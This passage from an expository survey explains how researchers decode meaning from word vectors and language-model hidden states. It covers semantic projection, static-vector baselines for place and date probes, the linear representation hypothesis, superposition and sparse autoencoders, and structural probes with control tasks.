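Gabriel Grand and colleagues call this method semantic projection and described it in a 2018 preprint, *Semantic projection*, followed by a journal version in 2022. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) cites the journal version for the finding that such projections recover human ratings of size, danger and temperature. The preprint presents it as an advantage that nobody has to fix a list of features in advance. But this also means that any two words define a line, and every line ranks every word, whether or not the ranking means anything.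 The size and danger scores are informative because they match human ratings.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to time in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They build a line from early texts to late ones, such as from the first to the last State of the Union addresses between 1988 and 2019, and rank texts along it. As a control, for a dense set of daily news, they also build lines from randomly chosen days, which should produce no chronological order if the method works. They report that projections recover meaningful orderings in both time and space. Their vectors aren't static, because they come from commercial models that process a whole text, but this kind of projection might need only the vocabulary of the period.

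### Places and dates

Words also carry information about where things are. Barenholtz recounts that in 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word co-occurrences. He adds that later researchers used word2vec vectors to predict the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models did no better than word2vec at predicting city coordinates.

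The question became more pressing after Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to predict coordinates and dates from the hidden states of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and took the result as evidence of something like a world model. They did not test static vectors on their data, so Barenholtz did. He took 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from their release and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. He then trained the same kind of linear probe to predict latitude, longitude and year of death for names that the probe had not seen. The measure is R²:

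R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always guesses the average, and below 0 if it does worse than that. Probes on averaged word vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. In Barenholtz's own run, Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death.

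The average of a name's word vectors is the same for every place or person with that name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The table covers only items that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
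|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz emphasizes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. They do match on R², but Pythia's median error for places is less than half that of the article vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few predictions on the wrong side of the world can hide a model's much smaller error on a typical place. The article vectors also have an advantage because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which the language models must infer from the name, and because Wikipedia is the source of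 both the datasets and the vectors' training text. He presents the article vectors as proof that fixed associations can suffice once the right referent is known, and does not claim that the comparison is fair.

Most of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from getting the country or century right. Guessing the average location for each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Knowing only the century in which each person died would give 1.00 after rounding, because the historical figures span nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, so Llama-2's predictions are better but still order places poorly. Within centuries, no model orders people meaningfully.

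One would expect word associations to reveal countries and centuries, since places in one country share a language and institutions, and people of one century share events. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are closest to those of place names at the edges of the map. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words refers to a coordinate, but individual words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

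A probe that had found a map should also work on a continent missing from its training data. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, probes on every type of vector, including the hidden states of both language models, did worse than guessing the average. With whole periods held out, probes for year of death reached an R² of 0.19 on Llama-2 and 0.11 on Pythia, and stayed below zero on the static vectors. The language models' advantage is small, but sorting people into centuries seen in training can't produce it.

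The rows of Llama-2's own embedding matrix, averaged over the tokens of a name, reach 0.53 and 0.60 on coordinates, about the same as GloVe and word2vec. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy must come from its layers, which may combine the parts of a name and add facts about the place. Even then, the layers could be drawing on knowledge stored in the model's weights, since the text in these tests contains only the name.

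### Sentences about pain and emotion

Barenholtz also tested claims about inner states. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction in the hidden states of 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Their main set contains 200 sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe some kind of pain, and the other half are controls about fear, sadness, ordinary sensations and other subjects. The direction is the average hidden state for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the main ways the controls differ from each other.

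The same recipe works on averaged word vectors. On sentences from outside the training data, the resulting static direction scores a random pain sentence above a random control 85 to 88 percent of the time. The language models do so 91 to 100 percent of the time, and a keyword count does so at most 73 percent of the time. So ruling out keywords does not rule out word associations. The static direction is less accurate when the comparison is with intense positive experiences. It ranks the pain sentence higher only 66 to 71 percent of the time, while the language models separate the two in every case. A plausible reason is that a word like "sharp" has the same static vector whether the text is about a sharp pain or a sharp suit.

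Barenholtz tested emotions using 709 short stories, each about one of twelve emotions. A language model wrote the stories under instructions never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8.3 percent for a uniform guess. The instructions keep "desperate" out of a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, but they allow words that usually appear near it. The stories from an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that follow that study's method. This makes the result weaker evidence than the rerun on places and dates.

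### The baseline for reading a current state

A static vector is the same in every sentence, so whatever a probe gets from it is stored knowledge about the word. A probe that finds the location of Paris in a language model's hidden state may have found the same stored knowledge there. A researcher who claims that the probe has read something about the model's current state has to show that static vectors for the same text wouldn't have given the same answer. Barenholtz proposes that every decoding result come with this comparison, which takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model.

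The average of a sentence's word vectors depends on which words the sentence contains, but not on their order. "Ana moved the key from the drawer to her coat" and "Ana moved the key from her coat to the drawer" contain the same words, so their averages are identical, and no probe on the averages can do better than chance at telling where the key ended up. If a simple probe can tell from a language model's hidden states, the average can't explain the result.

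Pairs like this are a stricter test than a higher score on the same list of cities. A language model that has read far more text than GloVe could have richer associations for every city and beat the baseline for that reason alone. Barenholtz accepts that his comparisons can't distinguish this from a real model of the world, and that Llama-2-7B, the largest model he tested, is much smaller than the models behind the strongest claims. He suggests testing items whose described place or date differs from the one usually associated with the words, such as a story set in Paris, Texas. The comparison also doesn't bear on experiments that change a hidden state and observe the model's behaviour, since a static table has no behaviour to observe.

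## From words to concepts: directions in a language model

In a table of static word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a rough direction for gender. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the hidden states of neural networks. Under this hypothesis, when a model processes a text about a queen, its hidden state has a component along a gender direction and others along directions for the text's language, tense and mood. One could then read a concept by taking a single dot product between the hidden state and that concept's direction.

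According to a survey by Lee and colleagues, psychologists used the phrase in 1976 for the idea that people picture numbers along an imaginary line. Elhage's group popularized it for neural networks in 2022. By December 2025, Google Scholar listed 612 papers that used the phrase, 447 of them from 2025. It doesn't have the same meaning in all of these papers.

### Versions of the hypothesis

In a 2024 online essay, Lewis Smith distinguished the strong hypothesis that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction from the weak hypothesis that it represents some features that way. A "feature" here is roughly any property of the input that researchers try to measure in the hidden states or change by editing those states.

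Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that "represented as a direction" is itself ambiguous. They find three versions in the literature:

- Subspace: the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and between all similar pairs lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can predict the concept from a hidden state.
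- Intervention: adding a vector to a hidden state changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone, for example by switching the output from English to French without changing whom it is about.

These could come apart, but Park and colleagues prove that they are closely connected at the point where the model chooses its next word.

### A probe made from two words

Write h for the last hidden state and u for a token's output word vector. The softmax function divides the terms for "queen" and "king" by the same total, so the total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities:

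log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u_queen − h · u_king = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector, the difference between the two words' output vectors. A linear probe computes the same kind of dot product, so this difference can serve as a probe without separate training.

For example, suppose h is (2, 1, 1), u_king is (1, 1, 0) and u_queen is (1, 0, 2). The difference u_queen − u_king is (0, −1, 2), and its dot product with h is 1. "Queen" is therefore about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as "king". If the next word has to be one of the two, the probability of "queen" is 73 percent.

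This algebra works for any two tokens, including "queen" and "carburettor", and would work even in a network with random weights. The empirical question is whether u_queen − u_king points the same way as u_woman − u_man and the other differences of this kind. If it does, one direction serves as a gender probe for all these pairs, though the scale of the score can vary between them. This is how the subspace version leads to the measurement version. It also connects the static tables to the model's current state, because a direction taken from a fixed table gives a score that depends on h, which changes with the text.

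A probe trained on examples could easily learn a different direction. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe trained to detect French could partly detect maleness, because maleness helps predict whether a text is French, but a direction built from pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not.

They tested the subspace version on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair in a concept, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the remaining pair's difference extended along that average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the real pairs extended much further than 100,000 random pairs. This test is fairly easy to pass, since word2vec's offsets for inflections would probably pass it too.

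The measurement test is more impressive because it applies a direction built from words to whole passages. A direction built only from French and Spanish word pairs separated the model's hidden states for random French Wikipedia passages from those for Spanish ones, which the male–female direction failed to do. Adding a suitable form of the male–female direction to the last hidden state for "Long live the" also made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word.

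### Which angles mean anything

It would be useful to know whether two concepts are related from the angle between their directions. However, next-word training doesn't determine that angle.

If two output word vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), they are at right angles. Multiplying the first entry of every output word vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every last hidden state by 10 leaves all the dot products between hidden states and output word vectors unchanged, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the two vectors are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't favor either version. A researcher who computes cosines could therefore conclude that the two words are unrelated or that they are nearly identical, depending on the version.

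Park and colleagues resolve this by choosing a different dot product. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't be French and Russian at once. They call a dot product a causal inner product if it puts every pair of separable concepts at right angles.

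To estimate it, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so that learning that a random word is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the output word vectors, which records how much each entry varies and how entries vary together. When the entries are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each product by the variance of that entry. If both entries in the example had a variance of 1 before the stretching, the first has a variance of 100 afterwards. The new product is then 10 × 10 / 100 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the right angle is back. The same matrix turns a difference between output word vectors into a vector that one can add to a hidden state, which connects the intervention version to the other two. The assumption actually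 allows a whole family of such products, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing this member of it.

In Llama-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts are nearly at right angles under this product, but that doesn't show that the product has captured anything about causal separability. Lee and colleagues cite work by Satvik Golechha and others showing that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are also nearly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Golechha and colleagues also found that rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly orthogonal when no separable concepts are involved.

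The pairs that are not at right angles are more informative. The verb concepts form one block and the language pairs another. Some of the similarity among the language pairs is automatic, because French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both start from French. Even if the vectors for the three languages were unrelated and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5.

### Why training might produce directions

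Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to explain why the word pairs line up. Like Korchinski and colleagues, they treat each word as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

Part of their explanation repeats the ratio argument for word vectors. If the odds of a feminine word against its masculine counterpart are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are, then the differences between the output vectors of such pairs are parallel, at least within the space that those contexts span. This is exactly true if the concepts are independent, but real concepts rarely are.

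The other part is about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. Suppose one context determines only that the next word is feminine, and another only that it is masculine. After the feminine context, "king" should have almost no probability compared with "queen", so training keeps pushing h · (u_queen − u_king) up. After the masculine context, training keeps pushing it down. Training does the same to the difference between "woman" and "man", using the same two hidden states. Earlier work showed that gradient descent solves problems of this kind by settling on the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. Every pair poses the same problem, so all the differences end up pointing the same way.

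The proof treats the hidden states as fixed and uses only part of the training objective, so it shows that training pushes a model towards representing concepts as directions, but not that the model will always do so. In simulations of their model, Jiang and colleagues found linear representations even when the dependencies between concepts were random. They conclude that linearity is a by-product of learning to predict the next word and doesn't depend on the architecture.

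### Relations inside the layers

None of this directly concerns the middle of the network, where a model retrieves and combines most of its facts, but word2vec's arithmetic does seem to reappear there in some cases. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters by giving them examples of a relation in the prompt and having them complete a new case, such as "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to Beijing". For several tasks, including naming capital cities, capitalizing words and forming past tenses, a key part of the mechanism was a simple vector that a feed-forward block added to the residual stream.

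Hidden states also contain much information unrelated to meaning. The word "boat" refers to a vehicle that floats, but it also starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that this information interferes with word2vec-style arithmetic on hidden states, and that the arithmetic is effective only within a subspace that carries meaning. A different subspace, obtained from attention heads that copy tokens, works much better than raw hidden states for surface tasks such as finding a word's first letter.

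Adding the same vector to every subject is a very restrictive way to represent a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, allow a matrix as well:

R(s) = W s + b

In the formula Ws + b, s is the hidden state at the last token of a subject such as "Miles Davis", taken from an intermediate layer. The result should approximate the last hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". If W leaves every vector unchanged, the formula just adds b to s, as in the parallelogram rule.

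Hernandez and colleagues derived W from the model by computing the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of the output vector changes for a small change in each entry of s. Near one subject, this table gives a straight-line approximation of what the layers in between do, much as a tangent approximates a curve. If the layers do roughly the same thing for every subject, the average over a few subjects should also work for new ones. They averaged over eight examples per relation and scaled up the result, because the raw average underestimated how much the output changes.

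Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and kept only the facts that the model got right. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. Adding a fixed vector did worse. This need not conflict with what Merullo and colleagues found, since they describe one update inside the network and the map has to replace many layers at once. Applying the map to the subject's row in the embedding matrix also did worse, so the early layers must have contributed something. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards to edit the state for Miles Davis so that the model answered "guitar".

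A relation map can recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct 2 percent of the time. The relation map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first 54 percent of the time. The map recovers stored knowledge about the subject, so this result doesn't show that the model registers the falsehood.

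Other relations have no such map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6 percent of those answers at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, at every stage of training, a linear map works better the more often the subject and object of a relation occur together in the training text. Countries and their capitals appear together more often than companies and their chief executives. The parallelogram rule for word vectors also worked best on common country–capital pairs. But these are correlations, and Lee and colleagues list as an open question whether co-occurrence causes the linear structure.

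### Hierarchies

Many concepts contain others. For example, Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for such hierarchies in the middle layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated a separate map for each step in the hierarchy in each of five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for being part of Japan. To classify a place, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the place's hidden state.

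They estimated the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after Europe, the Americas and Oceania. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps ranked the correct parent first for between 52 percent (research topics) and 93 percent (organizations) of the facts that the model itself got right. Because the maps handle each step separately, their answers can contradict each other. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and classed the dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish.

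The maps worked best when restricted to roughly 150 to 250 of the hidden state's 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, a small share but many more than a single direction. Maps from one domain could often classify items in another, but edits based on them mostly failed outside their own domain. The directions that suffice for decoding a hierarchy are therefore not always the ones that affect the model's answers. In Qwen3 14B, the largest model, edits often failed even within a domain.

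### More features than dimensions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of these, because random vectors in such a space are usually nearly at right angles. Since the directions overlap slightly, each active feature adds a little to the scores of the others, which is called interference.

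A small example with three features in two dimensions shows why this can work:

boats = (1, 0)
music = (−0.5, 0.87)
sport = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text is only about boats, the hidden state is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so treating negative scores as zero leaves only boats. If the text is about boats and music, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both topics still show up, at half strength. If all three features are active, the vectors add up to zero and the information about the topics is lost. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Most concepts probably are sparse. For example, most sentences have nothing to do with boats.

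Arora and colleagues similarly argued that the static vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words. To recover the senses, they looked for about 2,000 directions that would let them build every word's vector by adding a few together. The vector for "tie" might combine a clothing direction and a sports-results direction, without anyone specifying that the word has two meanings.

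A sparse autoencoder does the same for hidden states. It is a small network that learns n directions d, with n usually much larger than the number of entries in the hidden state h, along with a rule for how strongly each one is active. Leaving out a constant in the sum,

f_i = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)
h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty for large activations f, so most activations are zero for any given text. The max step removes weak interference, as in the boat example. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

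Lee and colleagues describe two well-known examples of interpretable features. Robert Huben and colleagues found such features in the small model Pythia-70M, including one for words that begin with "w". Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote about the bridge. A feature like this doesn't fit Park and colleagues' definitions, because the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite the way "king" has "queen".

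Sparse autoencoders can show that a particular direction is meaningful, but they are poor evidence for the strong hypothesis because they can only describe a hidden state as a sum of directions. If a model stored something in another form, the autoencoder would still return a list of directions, perhaps many for a single feature. Lee and colleagues complain more broadly that dozens of papers cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing whether the hypothesis holds for their own model and feature.

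### Circles, spirals and onions

Several studies have found features that are not single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, as word vectors do. Other researchers report that models arrange the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral, and that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters does the same with the elements of the periodic table. A spiral can combine a line, which represents a number's size, with a circle, which represents something that repeats, such as the last digit.

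A circular feature, such as the day of the week, is an exception to the idea that each feature is a single direction, but it can still be decoded linearly. No single direction can represent the weekday as a number from 1 to 7, because Sunday would have to be both next to Monday and six steps away from it. But if the days sit evenly around a circle in two dimensions, a probe that computes seven dot products and picks the largest identifies every day correctly. Two directions together also give the exact position on the circle.

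The onion codes that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found are a clearer exception. They trained a type of recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a single running state, to repeat sequences of tokens. The networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution to the state and not by a separate direction. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the second letter counts for a tenth of the first. Two-letter sequences then have these states:

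| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The first letter is easy to read because it is A whenever the first entry is above 0.5. The second letter is harder. All four states lie on one straight line, and the second letter goes A, B, A, B along it, so no single cut can separate the As from the Bs. A linear probe therefore can't recover the second letter, even though the state determines it. To read it, one has to identify the first letter, subtract it and look at what remains. This refutes the strong hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general, but it doesn't show that transformers, which have a different architecture, use such codes.

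### What would count against the hypothesis

The weak hypothesis is compatible with all of these counterexamples because it only concerns "some" features. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes it almost impossible to refute. Whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the features in question. Evidence for the hypothesis is also hard to accumulate. A direction for gender that links "king" to "queen" may be unrelated to one for gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

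Some authors use the word "linear" loosely as well. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) represent changes such as negation as rotations of sentence vectors, which come from models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They present this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, while noting that their lines are arcs on a sphere. If both straight lines and arcs support the hypothesis, it is hard to see what would count against it.

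Lee and colleagues propose to replace the slogan with a claim about one case. A researcher has to name the model, the layer and position, the feature, and the range of texts, and then choose a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b exist such that

average error of (W h + b) as a prediction of the feature ≤ ε

For example, the claim that layer 16 of Llama-2-7B distinguishes French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with at most 5 percent errors could be tested and found false. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test. This definition resolves the disagreement about weekdays, because "the number of the weekday" and "the position on the circle" are different features, and only the second meets it.

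The test also needs enough texts, because with fewer texts than the hidden state has entries, some linear probe will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even arbitrary ones. For this reason, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) dropped economics and quantitative finance, which each had fewer than 4,000 examples, from their study of scientific abstracts in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*.

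### The last layer and the middle

It matters which layer a claim is about, because the theory and the evidence mostly concern different ones. The log-odds derivation needs the dot product between a hidden state and the output word vectors, which the model computes only at the end. The theorems of Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues therefore cover only the last layer. Most experiments, however, find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite such results for sentiment and political perspective. They also cite a study of six traits, including sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probes and edits worked best at layer 15 of 28. The spirals, however, appeared mostly in the last layer, where the theory predicts straight lines.

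Saglam and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared abstracts from six fields in 11 models. The fields became easier to separate towards the final layers in all but the Gemma models. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear boundary perfectly separated each of the 15 pairs of fields. They sampled mainly the later layers, so they could have missed an earlier peak in the deeper models.

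A result from Hernandez and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. Their map from athletes to sports worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then suddenly failed. They suspect that the hidden state at a name first encodes facts about the person and, in later layers, encodes information for predicting the next token. After "LeBron James" the next word is usually something like "plays", so the sport is no longer useful at that position. When they removed the words in between, so that "basketball" came directly after the name, the map kept improving in the later layers. If so, the best layer depends on what the model is predicting at that position. Unlike many facts about a person, a topic stays useful until the model predicts the next word. This doesn't explain why the middle layers should store those facts as directions, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

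## Decodable information: what a trained probe shows

Lee and colleagues count a feature as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b predict it from hidden states with little error. In practice, researchers find W and b by training a probe. To see whether hidden states contain the part of speech of each word, for example, they start with sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on. They run the sentences through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record each word's hidden state h at one layer. They then fit a classifier:

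scores = W h + b

W has one row per label, b has one number per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. With 45 labels and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, even this simple probe has 46,125 adjustable numbers, so it can fit many accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers therefore judge the probe only by its accuracy on sentences that they kept out of training.

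Like Lee and colleagues' definition, "decodable" only makes sense for a particular property, layer and set of texts, and it also depends on the kind of probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, from its hidden states along the way. At the best layer, a linear probe was right 31.85 percent of the time, and an attention probe, which can weigh and combine the states at many positions, was right 87.98 percent of the time. Results can also depend on how the property is defined. Lee and colleagues recount that in a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones but almost perfectly at telling "mine" from "yours". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) says that failure shows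 only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

### Parse trees as distances

A probe can also test for a whole structure. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are neighbours, but it is the chef who was out of food. Linguists represent this with a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. "Chef" is one step from "was" in the tree, and "store" is four steps from it. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B, the same for all sentences, such that

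‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between word i and word j

Here is an invented example with hidden states of three numbers:

chef = (0, 0, 4)
was = (1, 0, −1)
store = (0, 1.73, 4)

The squared distance is 26 between "chef" and "was" but only 3 between "chef" and "store", so these distances can't be used to find the tree. But the third number might encode something unrelated to grammar. If B deletes it, the squared distances become 1 between "chef" and "was", 3 between "chef" and "store" and 4 between "was" and "store", which are the numbers of steps between those words in the tree.

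Hewitt and Manning use squared distances because these work better in practice. Pythagoras' theorem may explain why. If every link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances can't do this for most trees. For example, if three words all depend on a fourth, the fourth would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible.

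Hewitt and Manning trained the probe by adjusting B to minimize the average gap between the two sides of the formula over all pairs of words in a corpus of parsed news text. For each new sentence, they then linked all the words using the smallest possible total distance and counted how many links matched the human parse.

| Vectors | Correct links | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
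| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors over the sentence | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| ELMo word vectors passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it has the same size and access to context as ELMo's first layer. The trees the probe extracted from it were mostly simple variations on linking each word to the next. With BERT-large, the probe got 22.7 percentage points more of the links right, so training must have made the trees much easier to extract. The probe needed only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large's hidden states to reach its full score.

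Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies it to the residual stream with 64 dimensions and scores each of 42 grammatical relations separately. But in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the original work, Hewitt cautions that such studies show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon "in a manner extractable by my probe", not directly whether the model has learned it.

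### Why the presence of information is cheap

A structural probe and a parser both take in vectors and output parse trees. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), they differ mainly in what the researcher wants from them. Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse more accurately than their probe. But the network could do so by working out the grammar itself.

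The main objection to probing is that a powerful enough probe could in principle recover the input text from a hidden state and compute whatever the researcher asked for. A hidden state usually keeps most of what is in the input, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that it almost always identifies the text exactly.

Suppose a text describes a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. The hidden state (a, b) records only the positions of the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The lamp is on for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and off for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No linear probe gets all four cases right, because no straight line separates the two "on" points from the two "off" points. A probe with one hidden layer can compute

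max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. This probe would score 100 percent, although nothing in the model has worked out whether the lamp is on.

### Control tasks

Using only linear probes rules out this trick, but a linear probe can still memorize labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the label "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. To measure how well a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, then training the same kind of probe to predict these labels.

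Suppose a probe tells nouns from verbs with 92 percent accuracy. For the control, a researcher flips a coin to label each word A or B, so that "boat" is always an A and "drift" is always a B. A probe trained on these labels gets 88 percent of them right. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, this probe must have identified the words from their hidden states and memorized their labels. The first probe could have done much the same with the real labels, because most words are usually nouns or usually verbs. Its 92 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

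Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Here it is only 4 points. A probe that scored 91 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on the random ones would have a selectivity of 31 points, and its result would be better evidence despite the lower accuracy on the real labels.

The real results looked a lot like this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer to predict 45 parts of speech:

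| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one and far better at memorizing. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, the probe with 1,000 units did slightly better on the control (93.0 percent) than on the real task (92.3 percent). When predicting parts of speech, it often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the name separately and combined them itself.

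Selectivity can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps the probe predict parts of speech.

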